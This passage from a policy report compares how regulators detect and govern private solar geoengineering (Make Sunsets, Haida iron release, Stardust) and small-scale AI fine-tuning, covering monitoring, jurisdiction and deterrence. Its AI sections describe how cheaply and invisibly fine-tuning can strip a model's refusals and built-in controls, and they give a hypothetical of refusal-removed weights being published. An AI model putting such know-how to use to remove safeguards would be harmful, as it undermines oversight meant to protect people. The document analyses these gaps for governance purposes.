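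The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation worked more quietly. ETC Group says two of its staff heard a rumor of a large iron release off Canada while at a United Nations biodiversity meeting in Hyderabad on October 9, 2012. Colleagues from other organizations had seen internal Canadian government emails about it. ETC Group found funding documents online, contacted the Council of the Haida Nation and alerted journalists. The Guardian published the story on October 15, about three months after the corporation released the iron.

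Satellites had recorded an unusually large plankton bloom in the area in August, but apparently nobody connected it with iron until the rumor spread. Even then, the oceanographers who confirmed the bloom warned ETC Group against assuming that the iron had caused it. Another oceanographer, Charles Miller, thought it would probably be impossible to tell a bloom caused by the added iron from a natural one, because that patch of ocean is naturally rich in iron.

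Canadian officials knew about the project without help from satellites or campaigners, so better surveillance would have told the government little new. Jones (2012), in *Canadian government 'knew about sea fertilizing'*, reported the organizers' claim that officials knew of the project and did not stop it. Common Dreams (2012) relayed a Guardian report of correspondence indicating that Environment Canada officers had met the company. Lavoie (2012), in *Dumping of iron in the ocean stirs wave of controversy*, reported that the president of the Vancouver Aquarium had also known beforehand.

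Make Sunsets launched its first two balloons in Mexico in April 2022, and most people learned of them eight months later, when MIT Technology Review ran an article. Its source was Iseman, who said the company was partly about provocation, according to Newshub's *Geoengineering* (2022). The company's own website also described the launches, Leffer noted in December 2022. Sustainability Times says the founders had kept fairly quiet until then, but Legal Planet's *A dangerous disruption* (2023) reports that they hoped to shake up a stalled debate and get people talking about solar geoengineering. A reporter at a later launch stood close enough to cough on the gas, according to the reporter's account on a University of Chicago website.

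Stardust is the hardest to check. It announced its own fundraising, and what outsiders know of its experiments comes mostly from its executives. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, wrote that the company had published nothing about its outdoor activity. In February 2026, LatestLY reported that Yedvab was ruling out outdoor experiments for the time being. A month later, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that they could begin in April. Outsiders have no measurements that could show whether they have begun.

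Disclosure of one kind or another revealed all four ventures, but this is limited evidence that disclosure usually reveals private interventions, because the list omits any that nobody disclosed and no instrument detected. If only one in ten were disclosed, there would have been about forty ventures, and we would still know of only four. All four also needed customers or investors, which gave them an unusual reason to talk about their work. A hobbyist who needed neither could launch a balloon without telling anyone.

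Openness can also hurt a project. Harvard's scientists proposed SCoPEx publicly in 2014, the university later appointed an independent advisory committee, and the project had ended by March 2024. A University of Washington team kept quieter about its experiment in Alameda, California, where it sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study how the particles spread. The secrecy seems to have been deliberate, according to Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere*. Local officials learned the full scope only after the press had covered the experiment, and the city council stopped it the same year. Talati, who sat on the SCoPEx committee, writes that some scientists are now considering whether to be less transparent. A regulator who learns about small actors mainly from what they choose to disclose therefore has a reason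 to keep disclosure from hurting them too much.

### What instruments can and cannot find

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has been building a network to detect unusual particles in the stratosphere, with money that Congress first provided in 2020. *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), a New York Times report reproduced by NOAA, describes how, every few weeks, researchers in Boulder, Colorado, release a balloon that climbs to about 90,000 feet. It carries a six-pound device that draws in air and shines a laser through it, and the scattered light shows how many particles there are and how big they are. Similar balloons go up less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Réunion and Antarctica. Satellites cover much more of the sky but detect only large amounts of particles.

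If a balloon found too many particles, NOAA would mount a more sensitive instrument, which measures sulfur dioxide, on one of NASA's few high-altitude aircraft. The program's lead scientist thought his team could get the instrument airborne within three weeks, for $1 million to $1.5 million in flight time. Sandia National Laboratories has an algorithm that works backward from a plume to estimate how much material went up, and perhaps where and when. Its developers tested it on data from the Mount Pinatubo eruption.

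Detecting an intervention depends on knowing what is normal in the stratosphere. Volcanoes and large wildfires put particles there at irregular intervals, and a little of the sulfur from factories and power stations drifts up too. NOAA wanted regular launches from seven sites for three to five years before it would trust its judgment of what is unusual. At the end of 2024, the United States was still years from being ready. Some satellites that monitor the stratosphere are also going out of service without replacement, according to Reflective, a nonprofit that plans research on solar geoengineering.

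A little arithmetic shows why a single balloon is hopeless to look for. The 1,715 grams of sulfur dioxide in Make Sunsets' reported load is about 27 moles. At an altitude of 20 kilometers, a cubic meter of air contains about 3 moles. The aircraft's instrument can measure one part per trillion, so the gas could raise the concentration by that much in

27 ÷ (3 × 10^−12) = 9 × 10^12 cubic meters of air,

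a slab one kilometer thick and about 95 kilometers on each side. A plane that crossed the slab at the right moment might just register the gas, if natural variation didn't hide it. But the crew would have to know where to fly, and three weeks after the launch the wind would have carried the plume thousands of kilometers and thinned it out. What may be the world's most sensitive detector of sulfur dioxide would therefore still need a tip-off from Iseman.

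A cooling program is another matter, although even that might escape notice at first. A report from the German climate computing center DKRZ found that a release of one million tonnes of sulfur a year could not be distinguished from natural variation during its first month. That is the low end of what Horton and colleagues say would cool the planet by 1°C. But the particles accumulate. If they last about a year on average, the amount aloft after t years is

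annual release × (1 − e^(−t)),

which is 8 percent of a year's supply after one month and 63 percent after twelve. The signal grows roughly eightfold while the operator is still in its first year.

The operator would also have to hide the aircraft. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how several states might coordinate a program, puts the fleet at about 2,000 planes at full scale. Even the smaller fleet that Horton and colleagues consider would need factories, runways and fuel, and spies or satellite photographs would probably reveal those before anyone detected the particles.

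Nobody has worked out which injections between the scale of one balloon and that of a fleet could be detected, and Reflective still lists the smallest detectable injection as a question for researchers. Better satellites may change the answer. In *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) simulated a proposed satellite instrument that measures infrared light from the edge of the atmosphere. In the simulations, it could detect the sulfur dioxide from very weak injections within hours to a few days, but the satellite is still only a concept.

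Particles are also easier to detect than to trace to whoever released them, because the stratosphere mixes them. *From Particles to Policy* proposes adding identifiable tags to manufactured particles so that inspectors can audit them. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), Amyad Spector of Stardust and three co-authors make the related argument that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools governments would need. Stardust hopes to sell such a particle, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Tags would identify only those who had agreed to use them, and not, for example, someone releasing sulfur dioxide from a parking lot.

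### A duty to report in advance

American officials shouldn't need instruments to learn of a launch in their own country. Under the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, anyone who sets out to change the composition, behavior or dynamics of the atmosphere must tell NOAA at least ten days before starting and file a final report within 45 days of finishing. The duty depends on intention, so it applies to a man with one balloon but not to a power station that emits far more sulfur. NOAA's public page, *Weather Modification Project Reports*, specifically includes solar radiation management experiments. Knowingly and willfully failing to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

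NOAA has never imposed a penalty. *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that NOAA does not look for unreported activities. NOAA asked one solar geoengineering operator for reports only after outside sources had alerted the agency, and the operator had not known that the law applied. GAO does not name the operator, though Make Sunsets is the most likely candidate. Some of the Environmental Protection Agency officials who prepared a demand for information from a solar geoengineering operator had not known that NOAA's database of reports existed.

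The database isn't much help to anyone who does know about it. In February 2025 it contained 1,084 files, of which four described solar geoengineering. GAO checked a sample of 111 and estimated that 78 percent of initial reports had at least one error and that about a third lacked the required map. Operators complained that the form asks for a target area on the ground and an untreated area for comparison, which makes sense for seeding clouds over one mountain range but not for cooling the whole planet. NOAA posts reports up to two months after the end of each quarter, so the report of a launch could appear about five months after the launch even if the operator filed on time.

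The private climate actors therefore have a short record of compliance. Make Sunsets' first launches were in Mexico, outside the Act, and the Haida project took place in the Pacific off Canada. Iseman told NPR that he now files a yearly report. Stardust has not published the locations of its outdoor tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it had to report them. Friends of the Earth (2024), in a comment to NOAA, claimed that many geoengineering activities in the United States had gone unreported. The group counts greenhouse gas removal as well as solar geoengineering, so its claim rests partly on a broad reading of the Act. But a GAO official told Grist that many reports that should be in the database are missing.

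One state official told GAO that without accountability there was "no reason to report". A reporting requirement mostly records people who know about it and are willing to comply. To find the others, the agency needs an independent source of information to compare with the reports, but NOAA relied on hearing about them by chance. A notice requirement for people who fine-tune models would have the same weakness and could miss far more people.

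### Signs of AI work

Large-scale AI training, like a fleet of aircraft, is hard to hide. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the data centers take up so much space and electricity that satellite images and monitoring of the power grid reveal them. Observers can often see a data center under construction well before anyone trains a model in it.

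A small laboratory that trains from random values is less conspicuous. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost estimates takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, a common data-center chip made by Nvidia, manages something like 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a thousand of them would need

2.7 × 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.8 million seconds,

or about 11 weeks. The chips would draw around 0.7 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. Plenty of factories use more, so the electricity alone would not tell an official much.

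Sales and rental records are more useful. Somebody sold or rented the laboratory a thousand expensive chips. A cloud company would have an account, a payment method and 11 weeks of nearly continuous use on file. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) discusses earlier proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and notes that training customers tend to be large and identifiable. But sales and rental records do not show what the customer is training, and chips can change hands after the first sale.

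Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it harder to detect by cluster size. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million at the lowest threshold considered, 10^24 FLOP, and $3.8 billion at the highest, 10^26. A laboratory's employees may also reveal the run, and Rahman recommends whistleblowing as one countermeasure, along with chip tracking and forensic accounting. In the Haida case, leaked emails revealed what had been done.

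Fine-tuning gives almost none of these signals. At the same speed, a single H100 would fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens in about 75 minutes and use less than a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The fine-tuner has no colleagues to report her. If she rented the chip, her bill from the cloud company would be for an hour or two and look like thousands of others. If she used a smaller model on her own gaming computer, there would be no bill, and the shop that sold her the graphics card would have no reason to remember her.

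Of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, Ansari's survey rates 15 as relying on technology already in commercial production. This rating means only that the technology exists, and it covers models running on commercial providers' computers. Ansari acknowledges that people running open weights on their own hardware largely escape these mechanisms, and that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. Controls outside the model, such as a provider's power to suspend an account, may still work.

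Release is much easier to see. Uploading a model to a host creates a public page with an account name, a date and usually a description, and the uploader often advertises it because she wants people to use the model. Like Make Sunsets, Kilcher acted openly when he put his 4chan model where anyone could find it. An official can also examine the file itself. Subtracting the original weights from the modified ones shows where the fine-tuner changed them, but the official has to test the model to learn what the changes do.

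Uploads are hard to monitor because there are so many. Suppose a host has a million models, 100 of them dangerous, and an automated test that catches 99 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The test would flag 99 dangerous models and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flagged model in a hundred would be dangerous. The host would need a much better test, or a lot of staff, to find the dangerous ones quickly. It would also miss any model whose developer passed it to friends directly or through a file-sharing network.

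The remaining sign is the model's use, which nobody can watch directly once people run their own copies. The victim of a voice-cloning fraud can report it without knowing which model produced the voice or who modified that model. Like the oceanographers looking at the August bloom, investigators would then see the effect but could not tell from it alone who was responsible.

### Whether the signal grows with the harm

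NOAA's device detects particles by the light they scatter, and scattering light is also how they cool the planet. An actor who wants more cooling therefore has to release more of what the instruments measure. A regulator might miss a small release, but it would have very little effect, and a release large enough to change the climate would become obvious within months. A large effect is less dependable evidence of intervention at sea, where a bloom visible from space did not prove that anyone had added iron.

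Fine-tuning has no such link between effect and visibility. Harmlessly changing a model's style and removing its refusals can both take 75 minutes on the same chip and cost the same.

Some important fine-tunes can still be detected, though. A modified model does nothing while it sits on one person's disk. For it to affect many people, its owner has to publish it, sell access to it or use it on a large scale, and all of these leave traces with hosts, payment companies or victims. The contrast with climate interventions is sharpest where one person could do great harm with a private copy, for example by using it to help make a pathogen. Monitoring might then give no warning, and the last event an official could have seen may be the release of the original model, perhaps by a much larger company.

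The table below compares three sizes of act in each field. The times are rough judgments based on the cases and calculations in this section, since nobody has measured detection rates for most of these acts.

| Field | Act | What would reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | A few kilograms of sulfur dioxide released from balloons | The operator's own publicity or a report to NOAA | Eight months for Make Sunsets' first launches; possibly never if the operator says nothing |
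| Climate | A trial releasing thousands of tonnes a year | Crews, suppliers and airports; perhaps sampling balloons or a future satellite | Weeks or months if someone talks; unknown for instruments |
| Climate | A program releasing a million tonnes of sulfur or more a year | Aircraft and airports, then satellites | Probably before the first release; the particles themselves, some time after the first month |
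| AI | A fine-tune on one chip | The host's page if the author publishes it; otherwise perhaps only the harm it does | The same day if published; possibly never if private |
| AI | A small laboratory's training run on a thousand chips | Chip sales, cloud records or employees | During the 11-week run if someone checks; otherwise at release |
| AI | A frontier training run | Satellite images and power use | Often months before training begins |

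## Deciding whose law applies

An official who learns of a launch or an upload needs a law that covers it and a way to apply that law to the person responsible. Whether she has both depends on what existing statutes cover, where the act took place, the actor's nationality, and where the effects fall. Governments can normally regulate whatever happens on their territory. They can also regulate what their citizens, companies and ships do abroad, though many statutes don't go that far. Some governments also claim authority over foreigners whose acts abroad have substantial effects at home, as the United States does with foreign price-fixing cartels.

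A legislature can easily write a law that applies abroad, but enforcing it there is much harder. Police can't arrest someone in another country without that country's consent, and extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both places. In 2000, a programmer in Manila released the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread to millions of computers worldwide. The Philippines had no law against writing a virus, so prosecutors dropped the charges, and the United States could not extradite him.

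### What Mexico announced

Make Sunsets' first launches took place in Baja California, so Mexico had every right to regulate them. It just had no rule against them.

On January 13, 2023, Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, and its science council, Conacyt, announced their response. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) is more tentative than its title, which means "Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico". Semarnat promised a strategy to prohibit the practice in Mexico, and Conacyt promised to have experts review the science. The agencies created no offense and set no penalty or starting date. They promised to stop any "large-scale" practice, a term that does not obviously cover two balloons. They cited as authority the precautionary principle, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and a 2010 decision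 under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

Two months later, the ministry was still drafting an official standard and had no date for it, according to Climate Home News' *Mexico launches global push for geoengineering restrictions*. In April, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023) repeated the refusal and added that any such experiment would need the free, prior and informed consent of the communities whose land it used. Officials were still analyzing what legal measures they could take.

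Mexico does not seem to have followed its announcement with a binding rule. *No Governance Is Governance*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, describes only an announced "intention to ban". *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, a partisan guest post by Cohen, quotes a Washington Post report, apparently from late 2025, that still listed Mexico among the places where a ban had been proposed.

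Many people nevertheless took the announcement for a law. Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), an English translation published by campaigners, introduced it as the government "banning" experiments. EPA (2025), a news release from the US Environmental Protection Agency, described Make Sunsets as "already banned in Mexico". Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*, which had repeated the error, reports that the agency later corrected it.

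The announcement was enough to make the company leave. That January it promised to "cease its operations in Mexico (if there were any)", Gizmodo reported. As the parenthesis implied, Mexico would have had trouble proving what Iseman had released and where it went, even with a statute. By then he had told the Wall Street Journal about a single balloon rather than two, and he had neither tracked nor recovered anything.

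On February 21, less than six weeks after Mexico's announcement, Make Sunsets reported three more launches near Reno, Nevada. Janos Pasztor, who then headed an initiative on governing climate interventions, told Reuters that a launch from a neighboring country would have the same impact on the world. Iseman said he had chosen Mexico because particles released near the tropics stay up longer, and because he had a truck and camper there. He had not gone there to escape American law. Moving to Nevada required only a drive north, though the particles would stay up for somewhat less time.

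David Keith, a physicist who has long studied solar geoengineering, argued that Mexico couldn't enforce a ban because every commercial flight puts sulfur into the stratosphere. This is a good objection to a ban on releasing sulfur, but a weaker one to a rule that depends on purpose, like the American reporting law. Someone launching balloons in secret could lie about their purpose, but a company could hardly do so while selling cooling credits by the gram.

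### The Clean Air Act and a two-kilogram balloon

The location of the Nevada launches and the nationality of the people who carried them out both pointed to US law, but it was still unclear which federal statute covered the launches. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates balloons because they might hit aircraft. Iseman told Reuters that he had sought its clearance without mentioning the sulfur dioxide, because he knew of no rule requiring him to. NOAA replied that he should have reported the launches to it in advance, but it could only demand a report, not refuse permission.

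The EPA had known about Make Sunsets since 2023. On April 15, 2025, it sent the company a demand under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets the agency require information about emissions, and gave the company 30 days to answer. Its questions included how high the balloons released their gas and whether any had burst at ground level. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the balloons released it 14 to 15 miles up, over California and Nevada, and that the largest ones each held less than two kilograms. One balloon had burst near the ground in Mexico after hitting a barbed-wire fence.

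A demand for information doesn't prohibit anything. To go further, the EPA would need to show that the launches broke some other part of the Act. It has regulated sulfur dioxide since 1971, mainly by limiting the gas's concentration in outdoor air and having states plan how to meet those limits. That system suits power stations much better than balloons. David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, called the demand "ridiculous" and said that a century of launches at the company's pace would emit less than an industrial facility does in two days.

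Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, has since more or less conceded the point about scale. In remarks reported by The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* in 2026, he said that a larger release would be a more clear-cut potential violation than a balloon with a little gas in it, and that the one entity actually doing geoengineering was "doing almost none of it". By December 2026, when Green Prophet found the company still selling credits, twenty months of federal attention had led to a letter and some warnings, but the EPA had announced no enforcement action.

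This was probably a tolerable outcome for so small a company. But Bookbinder worried that someone else would release tons of material and no rule would prevent it. In March 2024, he and others had petitioned NOAA to write a strategy for regulating future projects and to require reports from American citizens who act abroad. The reporting requirement would have covered the launches in Baja California because Iseman is American. When the EPA sent its demand a year later, Bookbinder had not heard of any response.

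### Registering a ship elsewhere

No country has territory on the high seas, so which law applies depends heavily on where a ship is registered and where it loads its cargo. The American statute on ocean dumping covers ships that carry material from the United States and American-registered ships that load elsewhere. In 2007, Planktos, a Californian company, told the EPA that it would use a foreign-registered ship and load its iron outside the United States. American officials concluded that the statute would not apply. The company could thus avoid it without moving its office or any of its staff.

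The United States instead raised the matter under the London Convention, the 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea. The treaty's scientific advisers issued a statement of concern within weeks, but its member governments did not adopt a resolution until October 2008, months after Planktos had run out of money. In that nonbinding resolution, they agreed that the treaty covered ocean fertilization and that they should allow it only for legitimate scientific research, judged case by case.

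The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation was easier to bring under national law because it was a Canadian company that loaded its iron in Canada. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999 requires a permit to load material for disposal at sea, so it mattered little that the company released the iron some 200 nautical miles out, around the limit of Canada's maritime zone.

It was less clear whether the company had "disposed" of the iron. The Canadian statute, like the treaty, exempts material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, provided this doesn't conflict with the treaty's aims. Feeding salmon is certainly such a purpose. But the 2008 resolution had declared that fertilization outside legitimate research was contrary to those aims, which gave prosecutors grounds to argue that the exemption didn't apply. The resolution wasn't legally binding, but it could still help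 settle the meaning of the binding Canadian statute.

The answer was never tested. Canadian officers searched the company's offices in March 2013, and the company challenged their warrants in court, but the investigation appears to have ended without charges. The case was about as favorable as a regulator could hope for, because Canada had authority over the company and a statute that plausibly applied, and the company openly admitted the release. The company's claim that officials knew of its plans beforehand may have made prosecution less attractive.

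### What the treaties leave out

International agreements could fill gaps between national laws, but those on geoengineering mostly address governments. The 2010 biodiversity decision asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. It exempts small studies in controlled settings. Make Sunsets could not easily claim that exemption, since Carabajal and colleagues classify its launches as non-research. But it could argue that a few kilograms of gas don't affect biodiversity.

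The decision creates no offense that a person could commit, so neither argument would come before a court under it. Mexico belongs to the convention and could cite the decision as a reason to legislate. The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it.

In 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a stricter successor to the London Convention, adopted an amendment that would make the restriction on ocean fertilization binding. It takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it. By the mid-2020s, about half a dozen of the more than 50 parties had accepted it, and the United States has never joined the Protocol. Even in force, the amendment would cover only material placed in the sea, not balloons over Nevada.

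A more general rule covers pollution that crosses borders, and its best-known case involved sulfur dioxide. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence of injury. A company that has cooled the planet by a few billionths of a degree falls far short of this test. A program that cooled the whole planet noticeably might meet it in many countries at once, although proving that it caused a particular drought would be difficult.

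Craig Martin and Scott Moore propose a treaty devoted to SAI. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* summarizes their argument that existing principles might constrain a country in theory, but enforcement usually comes after the act and may not deter a government facing catastrophic heat. Countries harmed by its program might respond with force, and the law on the use of force would do little to restrain them. Martin and Moore therefore want binding commitments and an institution that could monitor research, prohibit unilateral deployment and make decisions collectively. To save time, they would build it within the Montreal Protocol or the UN climate convention.

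Their argument is about states, but such a treaty could also help with companies. If each member had to license or forbid private releases on its territory and by its nationals, Make Sunsets could not have solved its problem by driving to Nevada. But the treaty would restrain companies only in countries that joined and then passed the necessary laws. Governments have been slow to agree so far. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*).

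Jesse Reynolds, who co-wrote the balloon scenario, reviewed lighter alternatives in a separate 2019 article on proposals for governing solar geoengineering. Because states were doing little, he thought funders, universities and other non-state bodies could do much of the work of governing research. He also covered proposals for a moratorium on outdoor activities above a certain scale, patent policies for commercial firms, and liability rules or a fund to compensate people for harm. He warned that a moratorium would require agreement on some difficult details. Funders and universities could act immediately, but their rules, like the scientists' taboo, would not have constrained Iseman.

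As an intermediate approach, countries could pass similar national laws. In June 2026, a committee of the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, a forum for legislators from 23 countries, called for a model law on climate governance with provisions on geoengineering. Each country would still have to pass its own version. Legal Planet's *Legislating Sunlight Reflection in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) suggests that such laws name one responsible authority and say which outdoor activities need a permit. Mexico had neither in 2022 and could have adopted both without anyone else's consent.

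### AI laws that follow the product

For AI, the European Union instead uses access to its market as the main test. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Giving the model away can count as placing it on the market. The Act also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if its output is used in the Union. A developer in Reno can therefore come under European law, whereas Iseman's move to Reno put him beyond the reach of the rules Mexico was drafting.

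Earlier European data protection cases suggest how far regulators can enforce their law against foreign companies. Several European authorities imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition service from photographs it collected online. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and resisted paying. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the company's open model weights from hosting sites.

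In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but their size tests exclude small developers wherever they live. General laws on fraud, consumer protection and intimate images have no such tests. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators, some based abroad, of 16 websites that made fake nudes. Within a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. These sites had visitors and often took payments. A court might find it harder to establish jurisdiction over someone who only posted a free model, since American courts generally ask whether a defendant aimed her conduct at the state.

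State laws could also give way to federal ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so each law stands until Congress or a court displaces it. Displacing the frontier laws would make little difference to small developers, who would be affected much more by the loss of the general laws that apply to them.

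No treaty gives an international body authority over AI developers. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. It leaves them considerable choice in how to deal with private companies, so a country could join and still have no rule against releasing a dangerous model.

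### Two people, one model and four countries

Suppose two people in Argentina download a 30-billion-parameter model published by a company in China. They spend $18 fine-tuning it to remove its refusals and post the result on a host in the United States. A man in Germany downloads it and uses it to write fraudulent emails. Assume that Argentina has no statute specific to AI models, and that the original license allows modification, as many open licenses do.

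| Who could act | Under what rule | Against whom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine prosecutors | Ordinary criminal law | The two developers | Publishing the model may be no offense, and they never knew the fraudster |
| The Chinese company | Copyright and the model's license | The two developers | The license allowed what they did |
| The American host | Its own terms of use | The developers' account and page | It must decide that the model breaks those terms, and it cannot recall copies |
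| The European Commission | The AI Act | The two developers | Under the Commission's guidance, so small a modification would not make them providers of a new general-purpose model |
| European regulators | The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms | The host | They must show that the model itself is illegal content |
| German prosecutors | Fraud law | The man who sent the emails | They must find him |

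German prosecutors have the clearest case, but only against the last person in the chain, and only after he has cheated somebody. Argentina can reach the developers but has no obvious rule to apply. The Commission has a law that extends to Argentina but probably doesn't cover this act. The host could remove the page that afternoon without proving an offense.

The Chinese government is missing from the table because its rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public in China. It could have stopped the original company from publishing the weights. Once it had allowed that, it had no practical way to supervise a couple in Argentina.

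The answer would change if the model had a narrower, plainly criminal purpose. In 2025, the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Such a rule covers the model file itself, so prosecutors need not trace a particular image to a particular model. Anyone who has the file in Britain commits the offense there. If Argentina had the same rule, its police could arrest the developers at home, and the requirement that protected the programmer in Manila would no longer block extradition.

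### Moving a file is easier than moving a person

Make Sunsets' relocation worked mainly because its destination, the United States, had no ban either. The United States had the strongest claim to regulate the company, and at least three federal agencies had some authority over balloons, reports or air pollution. If Congress had already banned private releases by Americans anywhere, crossing the border would have made no difference. So the episode is weaker evidence that companies can easily escape regulation than it first appears.

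A developer who wants to change hosts needs neither a truck nor a launch site. A compressed copy of the 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes. Over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, moving it to another country takes

15 × 8 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes. She can post it in several countries at once, and people she has never met may already have done so. For the file, then, relocation is far easier than it was for the balloons.

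But the developer herself stays where she was, so her government can still order her to take down her pages, seize her computers or prosecute her for an upload she made from home to a server abroad. To escape that, she would have to emigrate, which would be much harder for most hobbyists than returning to his own country was for Iseman. The exception is a developer whom nobody can identify, because her government can't tell that it has authority over her.

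Emigrating also doesn't remove a duty that depends on where a developer offers its model. A small company that moves from Berlin to Buenos Aires remains subject to the AI Act if it keeps offering a covered model to Europeans. It could withdraw from Europe instead. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to people and companies based in the EU. A business that withdraws loses customers, so officials have some leverage over firms that want European revenue. A hobbyist who earns nothing from her model has no revenue to lose when a country shuts her out, and her license terms won't stop a European from downloading somebody else's copy.

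Iseman had to relocate because he wanted to keep launching, and each new launch gave the authorities in the new place another chance to act. A developer, by contrast, may need to publish a model only once. If her government later bans it, she can comply by deleting the file and stay where she is, while other people keep distributing the model from countries the ban doesn't reach.

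## Deterring small actors through reputation, money and law

None of the four private climate ventures appears to have paid a fine, but two have stopped. Scientists, campaigners and officials condemned all four. Such criticism can drive away a venture's investors, partners or customers even if no case reaches court. How much harm it does depends on what the venture needs from other people.

### What happened after the condemnation

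Planktos ran out of money. In February 2008 the company postponed its voyages indefinitely and blamed its failure to raise funds on a "disinformation campaign" by opponents of carbon offsets. It soon sold its ship and dismissed its staff. The campaigners probably contributed to its failure, but Planktos also had a weak product, because no official carbon market accepted credits for feeding plankton. Other such companies failed too. *Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance* (Surprise, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) names two, GreenSea Ventures and Climos, that announced similar plans and met the same resistance.

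Despite his bad reputation, Russ George found a new backer within four years in the village of Old Massett, whose several hundred residents lent about 2.5 million Canadian dollars to the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. After the scandal over the iron release, the corporation removed him as a director in May 2013 and tried to present itself as a scientific project. It later published its data but never made a second release. Condemnation ended George's part in both his earlier project and this one, but this time only after the iron had been released.

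SCoPEx had enough money, since rich donors, including Bill Gates, had supported Harvard's geoengineering program. But it also needed the university's approval and a place to fly. After losing the Swedish flight in 2021, it remained on hold until Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment was over. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that opposition from community groups and campaigners also ended a university-led experiment in Britain.

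Make Sunsets has kept launching balloons since the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it in April 2025. It had launched 147 by then, according to Inside Climate News, and the later count of 213 means it has launched at least 66 more. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes a launch as recent as February 2026.

The criticism of the founders was personal. In University of New Mexico's *confronting our new reality* (2024), Sikina Jinnah, a professor who has studied geoengineering, calls them "a couple of tech bros" with no expertise in what they claim to do. Investors kept funding the company. It had raised about $750,000 when the Mexican launches became news in December 2022, and Michigan Public (2024) put the total at more than $1.2 million sixteen months later. One backer, the billionaire Tim Draper, said that he loved the team and that the science worked. More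 than 870 people have bought cooling credits, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*.

But notoriety has not made the company profitable. In May 2025 it took in $9,414, spent $40,135 and held $969,009 in cash, Green Prophet reported. By November 2026 its monthly revenue had grown by less than a thousand dollars. Its cash had fallen by about $442,000 in eighteen months, or about $24,500 a month. At that rate the rest would last about 21 more months, though Green Prophet puts it at 13. The investment bank Jefferies warned clients in 2024 that a market in cooling credits was unlikely to be viable, partly because the cooling from a gram of gas varies with place and season and ends decades before the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Make Sunsets may well close for lack of customers without any regulator having acted.

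### Stardust and its critics

Stardust is a harder case. It hopes to sell to governments, so it ought to care what scientists think of it, yet it raised a record sum while disregarding much of what they had asked for. Lowercarbon Capital, a climate fund co-founded by the billionaire Chris Sacca, led the $60 million round in October 2025. The other backers included ten more firms and the venture arm of Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company, according to *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025).

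That December, in *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*, Hiar (2025) reported that he and his colleagues at E&E News had found more than $115.8 million in funding for nine startups in the field, nearly 65 percent of it for Stardust. The total includes some companies whose main business is something else. About $28.7 million went to Reflect Orbital, which plans to use satellite mirrors to shine sunlight onto the Earth at night and regards shading the planet as a possible second use. Another company, Gama, designs solar sails for spacecraft. Stardust and Make Sunsets, the two that work on particles in the stratosphere, account for roughly $76 million.

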